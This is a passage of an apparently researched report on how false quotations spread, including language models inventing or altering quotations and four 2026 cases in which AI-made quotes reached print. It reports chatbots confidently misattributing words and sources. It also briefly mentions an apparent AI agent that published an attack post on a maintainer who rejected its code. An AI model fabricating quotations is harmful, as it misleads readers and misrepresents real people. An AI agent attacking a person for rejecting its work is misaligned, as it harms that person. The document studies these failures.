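The label's effects were small. Across all messages, it raised belief by about 0.2 points, or a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, and explained less than 1 percent of the variation between people. It lowered the intention to ask the sender for more information by 0.24 points and slightly raised the intention to stay silent. The apparent increase in sharing was not significant after Vaccari and colleagues corrected for their 18 comparisons. The label had no clear effect on whether people intended to check the message online.

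Vaccari and colleagues conclude that responses to false messages with the BBC label were statistically indistinguishable from responses to true ones. The evidence for this is strong when the comparison is with true messages without a source. It is weaker when the true messages also had the label, because it relies on overlapping confidence intervals, and two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference in belief at 1.9 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of 1.96. The label made both true and false messages more believable, and it did not clearly help the false ones more. People's ability to tell them apart was limited and stayed about the same.

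This survey experiment has other limits. Participants imagined receiving the message and said what they would do, and they could not click the link. They had to look at the message for at least 30 seconds, longer than many people would spend on it in a real chat. The study covered two topics, one country and one unusually trusted news organization, and did not measure how much each participant trusted that organization. It also tested a logo rather than a quotation. When a false remark is attributed to a politician, a reader may believe that the politician said it while disbelieving what it claims.

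### Prediction 4

**People check a quotation less when it fits a well-known speaker, and so it lasts longer.**

McArdle's account is the most direct evidence that fit matters. The false sentence seemed wrong to her on its own, but she thought it would have seemed right next to King's real words, though this is one person's guess about what she would have done. The Jarre and Routledge cases also suggest that fit matters, since newspapers printed words that suited the person without looking for a source. The WhatsApp experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because although a trusted name made people less inclined to ask questions, there is no good evidence that it made them less inclined to check.

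Fame probably works against the prediction. A very famous speaker has devoted readers, searchable collected works and specialists such as Langworth, so more people can notice a false line. Bloggers traced the King quotation within a day. In 2017, the Republican National Committee marked Lincoln's birthday with a saying about "the life in your years". Critics on Twitter quickly pointed out that there was no evidence he had said it, and the committee deleted the post, according to Michigan Public. Jarre had no such following, and it took the newspapers weeks to notice the false quotation attributed to him. The quotations that go unchallenged longest may therefore be those that fit someone well known enough to quote but not famous enough to have many experts.

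People may keep repeating a false attribution even if it is exposed early. Shapiro wrote that he had long been resigned to the fact that corrections have little chance against a compelling distortion. A test should therefore measure how long it takes for someone to publicly question a quotation and how long people keep repeating it afterward. Judges who know a speaker's style could rate how well each quotation fits, without knowing which ones are false. The prediction would be wrong if people were just as quick to question, and to stop repeating, false quotations that fit the speaker as those that didn't.

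Such a test would miss the fabrications nobody has noticed, and those probably fit best. Planted quotations like Fitzgerald's avoid this problem because the inventor knows from the start that they are false and can time how long they last.

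## How language models invent and repeat quotations

Shane Fitzgerald invented a line for Maurice Jarre by thinking of something a film composer might say. A language model produces similar lines by calculating which words are likely to come next, usually without anyone intending to deceive.

### Why a model can produce words that nobody said

Developers train a language model on a huge collection of text until it predicts well which word comes next. (It works with tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.) To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, the software picks one of the likelier ones, and the process repeats with that word added. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

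$$\Pr(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(w_i \mid c,\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here *c* is the context, meaning the user's question and any documents supplied with it. The formula has no term for whether anyone ever said the sentence.

A language model can usually reproduce a famous line such as Martin Luther King's "Darkness cannot drive out darkness" because it appears so often in writing that the real words are also the likeliest ones. But if a user asks what Mayor Pratt said about a damaged bridge, and the training text contains one report of the remark or none, the likeliest sentence is whatever mayors tend to say about damaged bridges, perhaps "The safety of our residents has to come first." Small errors also add up. If a model has a 97 percent chance of getting each word right, it will reproduce a 20-word quotation exactly only about 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰).

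The model could answer that it has no record of Pratt's words, but its training may discourage that. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, cites research on this problem by the chatbot maker OpenAI. Developers' tests usually reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. In the EBU study, assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

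Many chatbots now search the web and add the pages they find to the context, which makes the words on those pages much more likely to appear in the answer. This works only if the search finds the right page. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about details in same-day BBC stories, such as figures, names and exact quotations. In 71.5 percent of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing adequate or a different page on the same subject. Some chatbots that lacked the article answered with general knowledge of the subject instead of what the speaker had said.

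Publishers sometimes cause the gap by blocking AI companies' software from their sites, as the BBC does. GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2 percent of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, although both often found the same facts elsewhere. A quotation from a BBC interview may therefore reach a chatbot only through someone else's copy.

*GRACE* (2026) tested two small models on questions about Canadian law, with and without the text of the statute. Both produced substantially more untraceable quotations without the text.

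A model can also have the right page and misquote it by putting a summary in the first person and adding quotation marks. If the minutes record that Pratt will wait for the engineers, a model might quote Pratt as saying, "I will not reopen this bridge until our engineers approve it." This summarizes the minutes fairly, but the quotation is false. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a test in which models listed parents' concerns from ten interview transcripts and filled in a field for the parent's own words. The instructions did not require exact wording. Only 46.9 percent of GPT-5.4's quotations and 40.6 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's appeared verbatim in the transcript, or 59.4 percent for each ignoring punctuation. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95.0 percent. The sample is small, but a user who asks for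 someone's "main points in their own words" is making much the same request.

Once a paraphrase is in quotation marks, the person using the language model can easily mistake it for the source's exact words. An Ars Technica reporter said he had accidentally printed ChatGPT's paraphrase of a blog post as a direct quotation, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

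### Accidental and requested inventions

A user can also deliberately ask for a falsehood, and the model generates it by the same process, with the instruction as part of the context. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures how hard AI-written misinformation is to check, includes a prompt that tells a model to present a plausible but incorrect claim as established fact and to supply a credible-sounding publication, an author's name and a date. Another prompt tells the model to change exactly one fact in a real article. A checker who finds the real article can see what changed, but when the publication is invented there is no original to compare.

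A person who asks a language model for a false quotation decides what it will say, whereas the content of a quotation the model invents by accident depends on the context and the training text. The two kinds should therefore differ in how well they fit the supposed speaker.

Some users ask for an invention without knowing it. The question "Why did Pratt tell drivers to learn to swim?" presupposes a remark that Pratt never made. When Suzgun and colleagues put small false premises into questions about real news, models that had answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary questions correctly got only 19 to 70 percent right. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. The study used altered facts rather than invented remarks, but a reader who half remembers a quotation could easily put a similar false premise into a question.

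### How often assistants get quotations wrong

Measured error rates range from almost zero to more than half, mostly because the tests set different tasks. Models do best when they are given the text and told to copy it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of medical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Formatting differences and marked omissions were not counted as errors. Eleven of the models attached an accurate quotation to more than 90 percent of their claims. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, compared with 69.0 percent of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's.

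Accurate quotations often did not fully support the claims beside them. Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of its claims, although they supported nearly all of them in part. For example, a model might write that Pratt closed the bridge because engineers had found cracks, but quote only "The bridge stays closed." The quotation is genuine but gives no evidence of cracks. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1 percent, so full support was usually available.

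Answering questions about the news is harder because the assistant has to find the text first. The best chatbot that Suzgun and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, got 69.0 percent. In a one-day comparison, accuracy across the six chatbots fell from 86.9 percent to about 70 percent when they weren't given answer options. The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Neither test gives a separate rate for quotations.

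In the EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from four assistants. They found a significant problem with a quotation's accuracy in 12 percent of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini, which accounted for nearly half of the faulty answers, and 4 percent for Copilot, which also quoted least.

A companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors into fabricated quotations, altered quotations, misattributed quotations and quotations without proper quotation marks. In an answer about Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, Gemini quoted a description of him as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" that was not in the cited source. ChatGPT attributed a minister's words, "balanced and fair", to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the page it cited named the right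 speaker.

Language models can change much of a quotation's wording. In an answer about the Birmingham refuse collectors' strike, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that workers "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 if they got no compensation. The BBC page it cited has "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Half of the 14 words in Perplexity's full sentence are new, whereas bloggers who pasted quotations seldom replaced even one word. Models also make composite quotes. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that GPT-5, when asked for the last three sentences of a speaker's passage, once returned sentences from separate places as if they were consecutive.

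The BBC's earlier study of the same four assistants, published in February 2025, found a similar figure, with 13 percent of the quotations taken from BBC articles either altered or missing from the article cited (reported in Owen 2025). But the BBC's figure is a share of quotations, while the EBU's is a share of answers that contain at least one quotation. If each answer had three quotations and errors occurred independently, a 12 percent rate for answers would mean that only about 4 percent of quotations were faulty. The EBU also counted only significant problems, which lowers its figure further. The BBC had opened its site to the assistants, so blocked pages probably don't explain much of the 13 percent.

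The EBU found that the share of BBC answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell only from 31 to 25 percent, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The first round used some paid versions and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some progress.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the reverse task. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools together answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT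 was wrong about 134 excerpts and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. The test measured errors about sources, not wording. The researchers ran each query once, although the tools can answer differently each time.

| Test | When | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Fourteen from six developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 |
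| Bloomberg (Forum AI) | 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini |
| EBU | May and June 2025 | Free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity |
| CJR (Tow Center) | February 2025 | ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3, Gemini |
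| Owen (BBC) | December 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise (GPT-4o), Copilot Pro, Gemini, Perplexity Pro |

The successors to the models tested in 2024 and 2025 copy supplied text very accurately when instructed to. None of the 2026 tests in the table repeated the EBU's count, so the 12 percent figure describes assistants from mid-2025 and may well be too high for current ones.

### Models as links in a chain

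When someone copies an assistant's answer into an article or a post, the assistant becomes one step in a transmission chain. In a study published in 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield simulated such chains by having the language model GPT-3 summarize a story, then summarize its own summary, and so on. Like people, the model kept negative, social and threatening content better than other content. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but later models also learn from what people write, so they could easily pick up the same tendencies.

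Later studies used longer chains, which researchers compare to the children's game of telephone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues found in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) that texts drifted more when the instructions gave the model more freedom. Ghafouri and Ferrara's half-lives of one to three steps for hedges and quotations are consistent with this. With a half-life of two steps, half of the quotations remain after two rewritings and a quarter after four.

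Quotations would survive much better in chains of exact copying. If each step preserved 98.9 percent of quotations, the rate Zhang and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 5, about 90 percent would survive ten steps. At Claude Haiku 4.5's rate, a third would survive three steps and about 2 percent would survive ten. The choice of model and instruction therefore matters more than the number of steps, at least over short chains.

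Models also drop qualifiers from claims. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which compares the answers of search-based models with the pages they cite, describes claims that lost a critical qualifier, reversed direction or ended up in a misleading context. It is unclear how common this is. Suzgun and colleagues attributed only 23 of 1,497 errors to a lost or misapplied qualifier, but most of their questions asked about other details.

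The EBU study contains an example of the last step in Prediction 1, in which a paraphrase gains quotation marks. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said of American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT then quoted him as calling the measures a "stupid trade war". The Radio-Canada journalist who judged the answer thought the news reports had probably caused the mistake.

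### How an invented quotation can return as confirmation

Suppose that a model invents a remark by Mayor Pratt and a newsletter prints it.

1. A search engine adds the newsletter to its index.
2. A reporter who wonders whether the remark is real asks an assistant with web search.
3. The assistant finds the newsletter and answers that Pratt said it, with a link.
4. The reporter publishes the remark, and the next person who checks finds two pages.

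A second page that draws on the same newsletter adds no evidence, though it appears to. If a genuine quotation is ten times as likely as a false one to appear on any given independent page, three independent pages carrying it multiply the odds that it is genuine by 1,000. Three pages that all draw on the newsletter multiply the odds by only 10, and a reader usually cannot tell whether the pages are independent.

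Search probably matters more to this loop than training does. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely repeated invented references already in the literature and generally made up different ones. If the same is true of quotations, a model answering without search will rarely repeat another model's invention.

The following cases document parts of the loop, though none follows an AI-invented quotation all the way from publication to apparent confirmation. The EBU's toolkit records an answer in which Gemini stated that the Danish and Greenlandic governments say Greenland "is not for sale" and cited a shared Gemini conversation. The words may well be genuine, but the evidence for them was another answer from the same chatbot. In a separate answer, Gemini cited a promotional site that publishes AI-generated news. In CJR's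 *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a podcast host describes searching for a remark that a Dutch-language article had falsely credited to them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, pointed to someone else's speech, which quoted the host on a different subject. A hurried checker might have taken the speech as a source for the remark.

Models do not reliably catch false quotations when asked to check the cited page. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models judged whether a cited page supported a passage of legal writing, and some of the page references were wrong. Among the difficult cases in which GPT-5 wrongly approved a citation for a passage containing a verbatim quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92 percent of the time. That figure is a share of GPT-5's mistakes, not its overall error rate. In about two-thirds of wrong approvals,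 models asserted that the page "expressly states" the point or directly supports it. A text search for the quoted words would have caught nearly all the mistakes involving verbatim quotations.

### Prediction 5

**Quotations that models invent by accident sit close to the speaker's known views, so plausibility does not expose them.**

The main reason to expect invented quotations to fit their supposed speakers is the way models generate text. A model with the speaker's name, the subject and perhaps a related article in its context will tend to produce a quotation that suits all of them. The documented cases mostly fit this pattern. Ars Technica quoted Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer who had blogged about a dispute with an apparent AI agent, as saying that "Communities built on trust and volunteer effort will need tools and norms". He had not written it, but it fits his subject.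 Perplexity's version of the union leader's remark kept her complaint and the exact sum.

Invented quotations rarely fit the speaker perfectly, and people who know the speaker well may notice. The podcast host thought the invented remark about "immersive knowledge" was "asinine". A reader noticed that the Times's quotation differed from what Poilievre had proposed. As with Prediction 4, such mismatches are probably more common in exposed cases than in undetected ones. The prediction does not cover false quotations that users request, because a user can ask for something outrageous.

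Quotations that fit the speaker may also spread less. People tend to remember film lines with less common words, whereas a model tends to produce likely ones. The line credited to Shambaugh is easy to believe but doesn't seem memorable. Quotations that models invent by accident may therefore survive mainly because nobody questions them, rather than because many people repeat them.

Researchers could test the prediction by having models summarize, in the first person, the views of speakers whose public remarks are on record. They would pair each invented line with a genuine but little-known one of similar length from the same speaker, then ask people who follow the speaker to pick the fake without looking anything up. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The prediction would be wrong if people picked the fake in at least three-quarters of the pairs.

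## Do these patterns predict what happened to AI-fabricated quotes?

The five predictions rest on research about people, and most of it predates chatbots. One way to test them is to trace individual AI-made quotations from the chatbot to the correction. Four cases from 2026 are documented well enough to do this, mainly because the publishers or writers admitted what had happened.

### A summary in the New York Times

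The Times's Canada bureau chief asked an AI tool for Pierre Poilievre's latest remarks while covering Prime Minister Mark Carney's new parliamentary majority. A Times spokesperson told Cyca that the tool had supplied links to a video of a speech and what purported to be quotations transcribed from it. The bureau chief could have checked the quotations by playing the video.

The sentence the Times attributed to Poilievre also called the defectors "turncoats" and questioned whether they had "any shred of integrity left". The Times published it on 14 April 2026 and ran it in print on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

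A reader named Iris questioned the quotation the next day, in a reply to the bureau chief's post on the social network Bluesky. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after her question. The spokesperson explained that the bureau chief did not use Bluesky regularly. The correction replaced the false quotation with a real one from an April speech and added an editors' note at the bottom. Willison (2026) reproduces the note, in which the Times acknowledges that Poilievre did not call anyone a turncoat in that speech.

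The printed page still has the invented sentence, and articles about the mistake repeat it as an example. Neither Cyca nor Pixel Envy names anyone who repeated it as genuine.

### A paraphrase in Ars Technica

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code from an apparent AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision. A post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website, and he wrote about it on his blog.

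The Ars Technica reporter who quoted the blog was ill with COVID at the time. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints his explanation. He had asked an experimental tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's newest post, but it refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words.

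In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh had guessed instead that a chatbot made something up because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI companies' software. The reporter's explanation is better evidence because he was describing his own actions. If it is right, ChatGPT had the genuine text in its context and the quotations were still wrong.

At least two quotations were false. In one, Shambaugh supposedly wrote that AI agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". Ars Technica published the article on Friday 13 February. Shambaugh and some of the site's readers noticed the same day, and the editors took the article down by that evening. The editor-in-chief apologized two days later in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026). The site later fired the reporter, according to *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated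 Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents.

Other outlets covered the quotations only as fabrications, as in PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The original link led to an error page when 404 Media tried it. Aftermath objected that news sites normally correct a faulty article instead of deleting it. An archived copy is still readable, and Shambaugh quotes one of the false passages on his blog.

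### Summaries in a Mediahuis newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch once edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and later ran the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the company's fellow for "Journalism and Society" and began writing a newsletter. In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch says he summarized reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Notebook and worked from the summaries. He then put in quotation marks what he should have presented as paraphrase.

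One of the people he misquoted was Emily Bell, a Columbia University professor and the podcast host who later searched in vain for her supposed remark. He quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding", according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026). The post was about an issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) and, as Bell recounts in CJR, quoted eight commentators, none of whom appeared in that issue.

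The Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, which Mediahuis also owns, reprinted some of the newsletter's posts. A Dutch freelance journalist, Menno van den Bos, grew suspicious of the post about the Review and contacted the magazine in early March 2026. His investigation appeared in NRC on 19 March. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, reports that the investigation found dozens of fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts, and that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements.

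Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch that evening, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. He admitted he had known for months that some of the quotations were false and had not corrected them. The two newspapers took down the posts they had reprinted.

### Twenty-six quotations in a book

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of reality, came out in May 2026. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that 26 quotations in the book, which has more than 400 citations, failed a later check. He had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and he believes it altered some quotations during editing. The errors remained after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

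The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* describes several kinds of error:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher never said that an advanced language model is "like a mirror".
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that two quotations credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* were not in it.
- Lee McIntyre, who studies attacks on truth, had used the phrase "a form of ideological supremacy" but not the words that followed it.
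- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, did say the words credited to her, but in a radio interview and not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. The words and the speaker are right, and only the pointer is wrong.

A Times reporter first asked about a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, then telephoned Rosenbaum on 17 May, five days after publication. Rosenbaum admitted the errors the next day, and the Times published its article on 19 May. *We Asked the Future of Truth Author to Explain* (Knibbs, 2026) reports that Wired had already run an excerpt from the book. A new edition has a quotation that Swisher confirmed, but copies already sold contain the false one.

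| Where the quotations appeared | First published | First known challenge by an outsider | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 14 April 2026 | 15 April | Corrected on 1 May |
| Ars Technica | 13 February 2026 | The same day | Removed the same day |
| Mediahuis newsletter | From October 2025 | Early March 2026 | Admitted on 19 March |
| *The Future of Truth* | About 12 May 2026 | 17 May | Admitted on 18 May |

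The accounts of these cases include no example of an independent outlet repeating one of the false quotations as genuine. The newspapers that reprinted the newsletter belonged to its author's employer. The quotation Fitzgerald invented for Maurice Jarre could be used in any obituary of him, whereas most of the AI-made quotations were useful only in the article that first printed them.

### Experts who do not exist

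Invented experts do turn up in one outlet after another. In *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) investigated "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", who supposedly practiced art therapy in Cyprus and advised a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Outlets including Glamour, Netmums and Tom's Guide had quoted her more than 30 times in the preceding months. Waugh could not verify that she existed, and her photograph appeared to be AI-generated. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her profile.

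The 30 appearances came about mostly because different journalists asked for comment and received new answers under the same name, not because one quotation was copied. There was some copying, since the Yahoo article that quoted her has nearly the same web address as the Tom's Guide one and is presumably a reprint. Each article probably also made her look more established to the next journalist who searched for her name.

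Press Gazette had exposed the same practice in April 2025, and publishers then removed or amended dozens of stories. The companies involved sold products such as vapes, CBD oil and essay-writing services, and apparently wanted links from news sites, which help a company's site rank higher in Google's results. The content of the quotations hardly matters for that purpose, as long as a journalist accepts it.

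Other invented people seem to have no such purpose. In June 2026 Techdirt republished a complaint by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF staff members in two months. After the EFF contacted the site, it quoted a sixth, an executive director named "Jared Cohen". In March, the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf quoted "Tamara Harema", who was supposedly chartering planes to fly stranded Dutch people home from Dubai. The investigative outlet Bellingcat could find no such flight, and the woman's photograph appeared to be AI-generated, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). De Telegraaf removed the photograph.

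Editors tend to catch invented people through details outside the text. Wired grew suspicious of an AI-written article by "Margaux Blanchard" when the supposed author made an unusual request for payment, and the Mississippi Free Press grew suspicious when an invoice carried the wrong name. Editors don't have an invoice to check when a fake expert emails them a comment.

### AI-made falsehoods on X

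Researchers have larger samples of AI-made falsehoods in general. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each had a Community Note, a correction written by users that becomes visible when people with differing perspectives rate it helpful. A language model classified 6,024 of the posts (7.3 percent) as AI-generated because a note indicated that they were.

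Drolsbach and colleagues then estimated how many reposts a post could expect, given its topic, emotional tone, images and video, and the features of the account behind it:

$$\log \mathbb{E}[\text{reposts}] = \beta_0 + 0.148 \times \text{AI-generated} + \text{controls}$$

AI-generated false posts received about 16 percent more reposts, 19 percent more likes and 12 percent more views than other false posts. The ratio for reposts is e^0.148 ≈ 1.16, because the variable for AI equals 1 for AI-generated posts and 0 for others. Vosoughi and colleagues' figure of 70 percent higher odds of a retweet comes from comparing false claims with true ones.

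The estimates for reposts and views imply that AI-generated posts received only about 4 percent more reposts per view (1.16 ÷ 1.12). This calculation is rough because the estimates come from separate models, but it suggests that people who saw an AI-generated post were barely more likely to repost it. Most of the difference in reposts goes along with a difference in views, perhaps because X's ranking software favored the AI-generated posts.

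The study covers quotations poorly because about 87 percent of the AI-generated posts contained an image, a video or a GIF. About 760 had none, and some of those linked to media elsewhere. An AI-generated video in which a politician appears to give a speech is also a fabricated attribution, but Drolsbach and colleagues did not count how many videos contained invented speech.

A typed quotation also has no visible sign that AI made it. If a chatbot invents a sentence and somebody posts it, the writer of the note will probably explain that the politician never said it, without mentioning a chatbot. Drolsbach and colleagues would then class the post as ordinary misinformation, so their comparison group may include many AI-made quotations.

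### Prediction 1: paraphrases lose their markers

The prediction that people drop phrases such as "in effect" and so pass on a paraphrase as a quotation is **untested**. None of the four cases shows a paraphrase with such a phrase passing from person to person. The prediction would be wrong if most people who received one kept the phrase or didn't repeat the claim at all.

Vandermeersch's case is the closest match. He knew he was working from summaries and still printed some of their contents as direct speech. That is the last step of the prediction, but it happened in one writer's notes rather than over several retellings. The Irish Times pointed out that his statement does not make clear whether the chatbots supplied finished quotations or he turned indirect speech into direct speech himself. The Ars Technica case also leaves unclear who added the quotation marks. The chat logs would settle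 both questions.

Bell could not find the thought attributed to her anywhere in her work, so she disputes that there was anything to paraphrase. If she is right, the chatbot invented the idea as well as the wording, and the prediction does not apply.

Rosenbaum's article about his book shows one way the error could start. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the chatbot's answer as a quotation credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". Anyone who repeats the quotation but drops "ChatGPT" from the credit will attribute the chatbot's sentence to the company.

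Details did change as other people retold these cases. AInauten's *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes* made Vandermeersch a former editor of the Irish Independent, and FeedBagel's *Senior European Journalist Suspended for Using AI to Generate False Quotes* made him a former editor of De Telegraaf. Both papers are Mediahuis titles and may be better known than his actual role there. A blogger who reprinted the Ars Technica apology misspelled the editor Ken Fisher's name as "Fischer" and described a single AI that had fabricated quotations to discredit Shambaugh. The agent that attacked Shambaugh and the chatbot that misquoted him were separate programs. Merging them simplifies the story, as Allport and Postman would have expected. But all these writers still reported that the quotations were false, because that was the news.

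### Prediction 2: exact copies, short extracts and little checking

The evidence supports the prediction about checking, but the predictions about wording and cutting are untested because people rarely copied the quotations. The prediction about checking would be wrong if people other than the speaker and the inventor regularly exposed invented quotations within the first few days.

The four cases involve more than 50 faulty quotations: one in the Times, at least two in Ars Technica, 26 in Rosenbaum's book and dozens in the newsletter. Outsiders exposed about ten of them within a week of publication, counting the "more than a half-dozen" that the Times found in the book. Editors at the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph reprinted posts from the newsletter without noticing anything wrong. Rosenbaum's editors and proofreaders questioned his citations, but the faulty quotations still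 appeared in the book.

The exceptions show when people do check quotes. Iris needed only the record of Poilievre's speeches from one month, and readers of Ars Technica could compare its article with the blog post it linked to. Both outlets have large audiences that include readers who know the subject, and both articles named an occasion or a document that was easy to find.

The evidence on wording is slight. FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) reproduces all 53 words of the false Swisher quotation exactly as the Times gave them, but the blogger was reporting an error and had good reason to copy it exactly. Bell, who was herself misquoted, recalls the false remark in her CJR article as being about "immersive knowledge", while The Irish Times has "immersive understanding". The difference may come from translation between Dutch and English, or Bell may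 have changed the word.

### Prediction 3: hostile quotations travel further

The prediction that hostile AI-made quotations spread more than bland ones is untested. Nobody has compared how often people repeated the two kinds when they were attributed to the same speaker. The prediction would be wrong if the hostile ones were no more likely to pass some threshold of reposts. The four cases cannot test it because the accounts include no repost counts. The most hostile quotation was the one attributed to Poilievre, and there is no record of another outlet using it. The fairly mild remarks in the newsletter reached two more newspapers because the same company owned them.

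Drolsbach and colleagues' data are more useful here, although they cover misleading posts of all kinds. Posts with a negative tone received 27 percent more reposts than neutral ones but 10 percent fewer views, or roughly 40 percent more reposts per view. Positive posts also received about 14 percent more reposts than neutral ones. This fits the idea that emotion of any kind makes people repeat a claim, and that negative emotion has a somewhat stronger effect.

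But hostility does not explain why AI-generated posts did well. They were less likely than the others to have a negative tone (61 percent versus 72 percent) and nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment. If AI-made quotations resemble these posts, many of the successful ones will be funny or surprising rather than angry.

### Prediction 4: quotations that fit a famous speaker last longer

The prediction that people are slower to question false quotations that fit the speaker is also untested, and the limited evidence is mixed. It would be wrong if people questioned these quotations just as quickly as ones that don't fit. Nobody has had independent judges rate how well the quotations in these cases fit their speakers.

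Rosenbaum's book allows a crude comparison, because all its quotations went through the same editors and came out on the same day. McIntyre told the Times that the ideas in the quotations it had flagged were "concordant with my work". Barrett said that hers were wrong as well as invented, because she does not regard emotions as reactions and tends to avoid the concept of truth. The editors, who were not specialists, let both sets through. Whether a quotation matched the speaker's views made no visible difference to them, which counts slightly against the prediction.

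An earlier case involving Poilievre counts slightly in its favor. In September 2024 the Canadian broadcaster CTV spliced clips of him together in a misleading way (Maher, 2024, *Conservative leader fights with broadcaster*). According to Todayville's *CTV News caught splicing misleading clip of Poilievre* (2024), he had called for a motion for "a carbon tax election". The edited version left out the carbon tax and made him seem to be talking about dental care. His party's spokesman protested the day after the broadcast, and within two days the party had stopped giving CTV interviews.

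The sentence in the Times was wholly invented, but a reader questioned it, and Cyca mentions no complaint from the party. The party may have let it pass because it roughly matched his position, or may not have seen it. CTV's clip also gave the party more to complain about, because it aired on national television and changed what he was asking for.

The invented therapist lasted at least four months, since Forbes quoted her in May and July and Press Gazette exposed her in September. She had no reputation for her words to fit, but her quotations lasted because nobody existed to deny them. Whether someone can deny a false quotation may matter more for how long it lasts than how well it suits the speaker.

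### Prediction 5: accidental inventions sound plausible

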